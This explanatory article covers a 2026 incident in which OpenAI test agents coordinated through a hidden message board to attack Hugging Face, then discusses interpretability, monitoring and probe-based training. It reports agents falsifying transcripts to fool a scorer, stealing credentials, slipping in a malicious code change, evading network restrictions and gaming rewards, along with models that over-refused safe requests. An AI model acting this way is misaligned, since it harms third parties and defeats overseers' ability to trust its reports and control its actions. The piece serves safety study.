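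METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that around 700 of these later took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to work out what the agents had been thinking.

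The investigators' main records were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. They gave only approximate start and end times for a run, so the investigators used the moments when an agent had checked the time to estimate when each action happened.

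OpenAI initially provided only about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. They contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and choosing records that way would also over-represent the agents most involved in the attack. For the final visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board. METR checked this larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages, and a likely author for six more.

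The agents had also tampered with the records. Many believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the approved way, so some found ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false entries of this kind. All those that METR found were small and obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but apparently printed "SPOOFTEST", though METR cannot rule out subtler cases.

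### How METR searched the records

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length, so they relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the full set 12 times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans, tampering with transcripts or helping other agents. They explained each passage they selected and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

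Some searches gave fairly clear answers. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did. Another search found no agents that manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer, which is some reason to take that reasoning seriously.

Other results were less reliable. An early search for deception missed all the false entries. The later search that found 96 transcripts with such entries missed the one from the agent that had started the message board. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

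GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding title, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by METR to review this, wrote that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying, but says it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. Repeating the most important searches with another company's model and having people label a random sample of the results would improve the analysis.

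### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Much of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An analysis agent read their transcripts and noted every reason they gave for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To obtain the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
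| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever might be useful | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and it notes that the two motives are hard to separate. An agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had judged them.

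The agents' actions are stronger evidence than the labels. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and stopped, but they carried on because they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so submitting the flag would have earned full marks. The days of extra work make little sense unless the agents wanted to pass and held this false belief. METR could attribute both the desire and the belief to the agents with some confidence because they closely fitted the agents' actions and the agents repeatedly stated them in their reasoning.

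OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler account, describing the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It says the agents looked to Hugging Face for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), goes a little further by calling the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

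The accounts conflict less than they seem to. METR traced the first interest in Hugging Face to an agent that wanted a private dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, which fits OpenAI's version of how the attack began. METR's sample comes from the hour when hundreds of other agents were joining. However, "trying to solve the test" misdescribes agents that already had the flag and, in many cases, had decided that their task was impossible. Those agents were trying to be marked as having solved it, so hiding the solutions better would not stop them.

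The agents are also unlikely to have misunderstood the task. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Nobody outside OpenAI can check these conclusions against the full records. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, with others paraphrased. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR says this removed nothing important to the reader, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted the computing credits, and it acknowledges that some decisions about the text were influenced by its wish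 to keep companies open to such investigations. Hugging Face confirmed from its own records that the stolen credentials matched, which is outside evidence of what happened, but there is no comparable evidence of why it happened.

### Was there a goal beyond the test?

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. Several ran experiments that could end their run to learn more about the scorer, and posted the results to the message board. The other agents urged one agent to finish early for such an experiment, even though it had much of its budget left. That agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to share its results.

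This looks like a goal beyond the agent's own task, but there are more modest explanations. The agents that volunteered often believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up little. Many were responding to direct requests and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so the model may have been applying a habit of teamwork in the wrong place. Throughout, the agents also kept the same purpose of finding a way for agents like themselves to pass.

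The agents also did not use every available means to pursue that purpose. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied. METR found that ethical concerns only rarely restrained the agents, but this episode is hard to reconcile with a single overriding goal.

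Evidence from other tasks points to a broad tendency to work around obstacles. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, during training on ordinary work. One agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Another, given a spreadsheet task with links it couldn't open, tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI trained the research model while these openings existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Agents with very different tasks responded to obstacles in much the same way, and training plausibly explains why. This suggests a lasting habit of getting past obstacles by any route that works, but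 it doesn't show that the agents were all pursuing some further outcome.

METR could not pursue the question further. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had developed in training. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and METR had no access to it, so the investigators could not recompute its activations or rerun its decisions.

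Investigators could learn more by running a few replays with the model, or with GPT-5.6 Sol as a partial substitute. They could restore an agent to the point just before it joined a simulated version of the attack and tell it that the scorer checks only the flag. If it submitted the flag and stopped, that would strongly support METR's account of the motive. They could also tell the agent that it may report an impossible task for full credit. To look for a goal beyond the test, they could remove the score but keep the message board, then see whether the agent still took risks to help the other agents.

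### Who noticed first?

METR used its searches to explain the attack weeks after it ended. OpenAI had received several warnings before or during the attack, but none came from reading the agents' reasoning or activations to look for misaligned goals.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were using a message board again in late June |
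| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A server failed under the agents' activity, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the server, closed the openings it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the attack the next day |

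Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause. The attack was over by then.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for released products, which it had left off to measure what the models could do, would have identified the incident as unsafe. It also says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and outsiders cannot test the claim.

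Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is sceptical. He argues that being able to detect misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. The numbers partly support each side. If a monitor caught only 1 per cent of the agents that joined the attack, and its chances were independent, it would still have caught at least one of 700 with a probability of

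1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9 per cent.

But if a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, it would produce 1,000 false alerts for every million ordinary runs, and staff would have to find the real alerts among them. The agents also ran on nearly identical models, so a monitor that misread one agent might make the same mistake with all of them.

The alert on 27 June was correct, and staff investigating it identified both the test and the message board. They still allowed the agents to continue, so a better monitor would not have fixed this failure either. Ten days later, OpenAI began the tests that led to the attack.

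## Would inspection still work on a more capable agent?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, which is why METR could reconstruct their motives. A more capable agent might leave fewer clues. But it might also be easier to inspect, if larger models represent concepts more clearly or if AI tools for inspecting them improve. Much of this debate predates today's tools, so researchers can now test some of its assumptions.

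### Three expectations

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a hopeful view in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He starts from the problem that behaviour can't distinguish an AI that behaves well from one that is good at appearing to. His comparison is the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping operation. Good behaviour while people are in control also doesn't show what an AI would do with power over them. "Digital neuroscience" could get round both problems by reading an AI's aims directly. Karnofsky distinguishes four levels of success:

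| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| Failure | Learn about as little from an AI's internals as from a human brain |
| Basic mind-reading | Detect deception or an unintended aim, and so get early warnings |
| Advanced mind-reading | Understand why the AI acts as it does, and adjust it until they can verify that it has no unintended aims |
| Mind-writing | Change the AI's internals directly instead of by trial and error |

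He put the chance of at least basic mind-reading at around 50 per cent if AI that could transform the world was less than a decade away, and he expected it to succeed given several decades. Anthropic found evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. This is a step towards basic mind-reading, though it concerns a belief rather than a goal.

The economist Robin Hanson expected ordinary testing to be enough. In 2023 he argued from past growth that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will probably within a few centuries start doubling every few months, most likely because of AI. Past trends suggest that this shift would take about a decade, which he considers "plenty of time" for the standard testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems, according to passages quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*.

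Hanson accepts that testing would fail if one system gained power too fast, or hid its intentions beforehand. But he thinks this would require several unlikely things at once. The system's owner would have to keep the key innovation from competitors, and the system would have to solve enormous internal coordination problems and have plans and goals of its own. He also argues that people control a technology best once they have experience with it, since nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control twentieth-century weapons.

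*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that growth trends are little help in predicting an unprecedented event. To predict whether one enormous nuclear bomb would cause human extinction, for example, people would study the effects of the explosion, not the history of the economy. One commenter disputed the claim about testing, arguing that most software has plenty of bugs and that the methods that make aircraft software more reliable are hard to apply to trained models. The commenter added that companies had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities and no mechanism to halt training if that measure passed a limit. Even if they had both, management might decide to continue.

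Another commenter answered that businesses track revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers left. The critic replied that a misaligned superintelligence would hardly drive customers away before it had taken over. Hanson's argument is strong for faults that customers notice. They would soon complain if the shop's agent kept charging them £4.99 by mistake, but they might never learn of faults that it left out of its reports. The events of 2026 give each side some support. Ordinary security tools detected OpenAI's agents misbehaving before they attacked Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue.

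Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that reading an AI's thoughts is helpful but that neither it nor testing will solve the problem. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that researchers are bad at reading AI thoughts, and that the thoughts will become less comprehensible as AIs become smarter. Even if reading worked, developers who caught a dangerous thought and trained the AI until the alarm stopped might only teach it to hide the thought. An AI whose preferences differ from its operators' really would get more of what it wants by subverting them, so any AI that is good at spotting opportunities is liable to spot this one. They add that developers wouldn't learn from an alarm how to build an AI with better preferences, and conclude that humanity should back off from the challenge.

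Karnofsky agrees with part of this. He warns that shutting down or penalising AIs that appear to have unsafe aims could select for ones that only appear safe, and he says he is much more hopeful if developers move cautiously. One remaining disagreement is about how people would respond to early warnings. Karnofsky values these warnings because developers could become more cautious, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that everyone would stop. The other disagreements are technical, and researchers have some evidence on them.

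### Do larger models have clearer concepts?

In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models encode abstract concepts in ways that are easier to read and hold across more contexts. Their colleague Nick Cammarata believes that larger models also learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. One example, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, is a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could mean. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception.

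His evidence doesn't isolate the effect of model size. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons. GPT-2 XL hadn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools and a different standard for counting a neuron as interpreted. His higher estimate for Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent, counts each neuron's two sides separately, and Qwen3-32B is newer as well as larger. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. If those results are correct, larger models are at least not becoming much harder to interpret by this measure.

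Some parts of a model look strange only because the observer doesn't yet understand them. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that responded to "pr", to coded strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. The combination looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings and found that they were "pr" words too.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also points out that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a complete list of each neuron's meaning wouldn't show which pairs matter. This seriously limits the search for goals,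 since a goal probably involves many concepts and the relations between them.

According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, methods that had worked on an artificially simple model with 512 neurons failed on larger, real language models in 2024 and 2025. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

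A model that surpassed people at science might use clear, consistent concepts for which nobody has a word, and a tool that describes them in English would have to pick the nearest human idea. The model might not reason in words either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks the field will probably move to models that reason in vectors, because vectors carry much more information than words. Monitoring written reasoning would then no longer work unless researchers found a way to translate the vectors.

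### Can one AI be trusted to read another?

Karnofsky hopes that AI will help people decode AI, and several tools already work this way. A natural-language autoencoder, for example, uses a copy of the model to describe the model's activations. The copy is useful because it has learned the same internal code, but it can also answer from its own knowledge. Fel and colleagues note that an external model's report may reflect what that model knows rather than what the other model was computing.

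A copy may also share the original's faults. Suppose a copy of the shop's agent describes the original's activations, and both have learned to seek acceptance. The copy might prefer descriptions that a human reviewer would like, such as "wants to fix the program". Rewarding it for accurate reconstruction would discourage this only if the flattering description made the reconstruction worse. METR saw a milder version when GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the Hugging Face attack and tended to take the agents' side.

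Yudkowsky and Soares describe using AI to inspect AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Weak AIs probably won't understand what expert humans can't, while an AI smart enough to succeed may be dangerous itself and unlikely to do exactly what people ask. This is a real problem when the inspecting AI has broad freedom to investigate, but an inspector doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it inspects. A probe, for example, is a very simple program that can detect some concepts in a far more capable model. Developers can also restrict a more capable inspector by giving it no tools or memory and asking only for answers that other methods can check.

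Tests with known answers can reveal some bias in a reader. For example, the developer could train one copy of the shop's agent to seek acceptance and see whether the other copy reports this. Passing such tests is limited evidence, because models can be made to mislead auditing tools. A reader from another company would be less likely to share the agent's faults.

### Can the readers keep up?

Google DeepMind's team proposes checking agents in layers, much as OpenAI reportedly does. Probes that need little compute would run on everything. Investigator agents would use replays and interpretability tools to find out what drove a suspicious action, but they would run rarely because they need far more compute.

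Suppose a company has 1 million agent runs a day. Probes flag 1 per cent of them, an AI judge reads those 10,000 transcripts and passes on 2 per cent, and investigator agents examine the remaining 200. At $300 each, about what METR's analysis cost per transcript, the investigations come to

200 × $300 = $60,000 a day, or 6 cents per run.

With ten times as many runs, the bill would be $600,000, but the cost per run would stay the same. The obvious bottleneck is therefore people rather than computing power, because they would receive 2,000 reports a day instead of 200. The company would then be tempted to let AI decide which ones matter.

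Inspection would be harder if an agent reasoned silently, because putting every activation into words is impractical for long runs. Investigators would have to sample activations and could miss a thought that appeared only briefly. Google DeepMind's team wants interpretability researchers to start automating their work now, in case AI also speeds up the development of new models.

### Training on internal readings

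Once a probe can detect cheating, a developer may want to use it to train an agent not to cheat. Fel and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, using an arithmetic game in which the model combined given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. The exact target was in a file that the model was told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates.

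The new method subtracts a penalty based on the probe. It takes the highest reading *M* in a run, compares it with the readings in a group of 32 runs, and adjusts the reward *r*:

*s* = (*M* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

The penalty's strength, *λ*, is at most 0.4. A solution on the first attempt normally earns 1, and one on the second attempt earns 0.9. Suppose one run opens the file, succeeds immediately and has *s* = 1.5, while another leaves the file alone, needs two attempts and has *s* = −0.5. At full strength, the penalty lowers the first run's reward to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and raises the second's to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so training now favours the honest run.

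File-opening nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96 to 98 per cent of the games honestly. The researchers measured both rates from what the model did, so these results don't depend on the probe used in training. They then gave the models chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, without any training on chess:

| Training on the arithmetic game | Opened the file in chess | Solved the puzzle honestly |
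|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| With the probe penalty | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

This is good evidence that the lesson carried over to a similar task, but weaker evidence about goals, since both tasks tempted the model with a forbidden answer file. The arithmetic game also had an easy alternative, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Google DeepMind's team is most optimistic about internal methods when they nudge a model from one solution to another, and warns that enough training pressure breaks these methods. A software task that an agent can't complete honestly would be a harder test.

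Critics object that this kind of training may break the link between the probe and the concept. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking as models write code, describes a feedback loop in which training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. A similar problem arises when developers penalise written reasoning. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

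The mathematics shows how the link can break. Let *q* be the probe's score for a run *τ*, and π(*τ*) the probability that the model produces that run. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

E[*q* ∇ log π(*τ*)] + E[∇*q*].

Training to lower the score uses both terms. The first makes high-scoring runs less likely, which is what the developer wants. The second changes the model's activations so that the same run gets a lower score, even if the model still opens the file. Researchers can remove the second term by treating the score as a fixed number.

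When Fel and colleagues left it in, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98 to 57 per cent over 150 updates, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Without it, accuracy stayed at 87 to 90 per cent. File-opening fell in both cases. A newly trained probe reached 97 to 98 per cent, so the information had moved but not disappeared.

A second experiment trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights to avoid harmful answers. The safer form of training cut a separate grader's harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests. When this training was extended, the models produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores but were unhelpful. In a long run that trained directly through a probe, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than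 harmless ones. New probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87.

A related method kept the study's largest model, which had 32 billion weights, and two smaller models from becoming more sycophantic. The researchers measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned an answer when the user objected. The method also preserved the models' general ability. Booth estimates that the models Goodfire has tested are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether their largely favourable monitoring results will hold at frontier scale.

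Retraining the probe is only a partial answer. In a tiny artificial network, the researchers repeatedly located a concept and removed it from the activations. When they did this at least every ten steps, simple probes could no longer find the concept, but the network still used it and a more complex probe could read it almost perfectly. The researchers argue that the right monitor can detect each change they found, but acknowledge that there may be changes they missed. Retraining also needs labelled examples, which nobody has for an unidentified goal.

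Other results are mixed. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probes to reduce false statements and reports that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a model with half a billion weights. The model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward, so even an accurate detector can be a bad thing to train on.

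Probes may also be unnecessary when cheating is visible. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment in which the cheating was mostly lazy and obvious. Hidden cheating almost never occurred during training, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it. Opening a forbidden file is also visible, but Fel and colleagues found that discarding the runs where this happened worked in only one of three attempts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) makes more demanding comparisons, including with monitors given the true labels and models trained without the loophole.

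These experiments partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, since training against a detector can defeat it while the information remains in the model. They also show that whether the detector fails depends on how developers train the model, and that behaviour can improve even when it does fail. Karnofsky thought that an AI would find it harder to manipulate its own "digital brain" than to behave deceptively, but the models in these experiments didn't need that skill, because ordinary training moved the concept. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention" to avoid suggesting that the model intended to hide anything.

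### Agents that change, and agents in groups

Inspection is simplest when an agent's weights stay fixed. An agent that updated its weights while it worked would no longer have one set of weights to save. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, changes once a day:

365 × 140 GB ≈ 51 terabytes a year for full copies

365 × 140 MB ≈ 51 GB a year if each day's changes take 0.1 per cent of the space

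A provider with 10,000 customers might have 10,000 different agents. Storing them is manageable if the changes are small, but an audit before release would cover only the version they all started from. Probes could also become unreliable as the weights changed, so the developer would need to keep testing them on new examples. The developer should also compare each version with the one that passed the audit, because comparing it only with the previous day's version could miss a slow change. Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked on alignment before today's training methods became dominant, say they expected even then that AIs changing themselves over time would be part of the difficulty.

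Memory files cause similar trouble, since two copies with identical weights can soon behave differently if each rewrites its own notes after every job.

With a group of agents, the whole plan may not exist in any one agent's mind state. In the earlier example, a mistaken note led to a deleted test and then to a truthful report of no failures. If three agents had split these steps, the developer could inspect each agent and find only a mistaken belief, an instruction and an accurate report. As in Nanda's point about neurons, the combination can matter more than any part. What the group does next depends on every agent's mind state, the messages in transit, the shared files and the order in which the agents act.

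Hanson points out that people mostly keep large organisations under control, although these are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with individuals. Auditors can follow a company's money and decisions without reading anyone's mind, and a developer can similarly record every message between agents and check what the group achieves. But the developer would need to restrict the agents to channels she can record, because a large group has too many possible pairs to monitor separately. The roughly 1,200 agents that found the message board before the Hugging Face attack could form about 720,000 pairs.

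An investigator could test a suspected group goal by saving all the agents and their files at the same moment, removing one message, and rerunning the group many times. If the group still reached the same outcome by other routes, that message was not essential, and the investigator would next change the agents' shared incentive.
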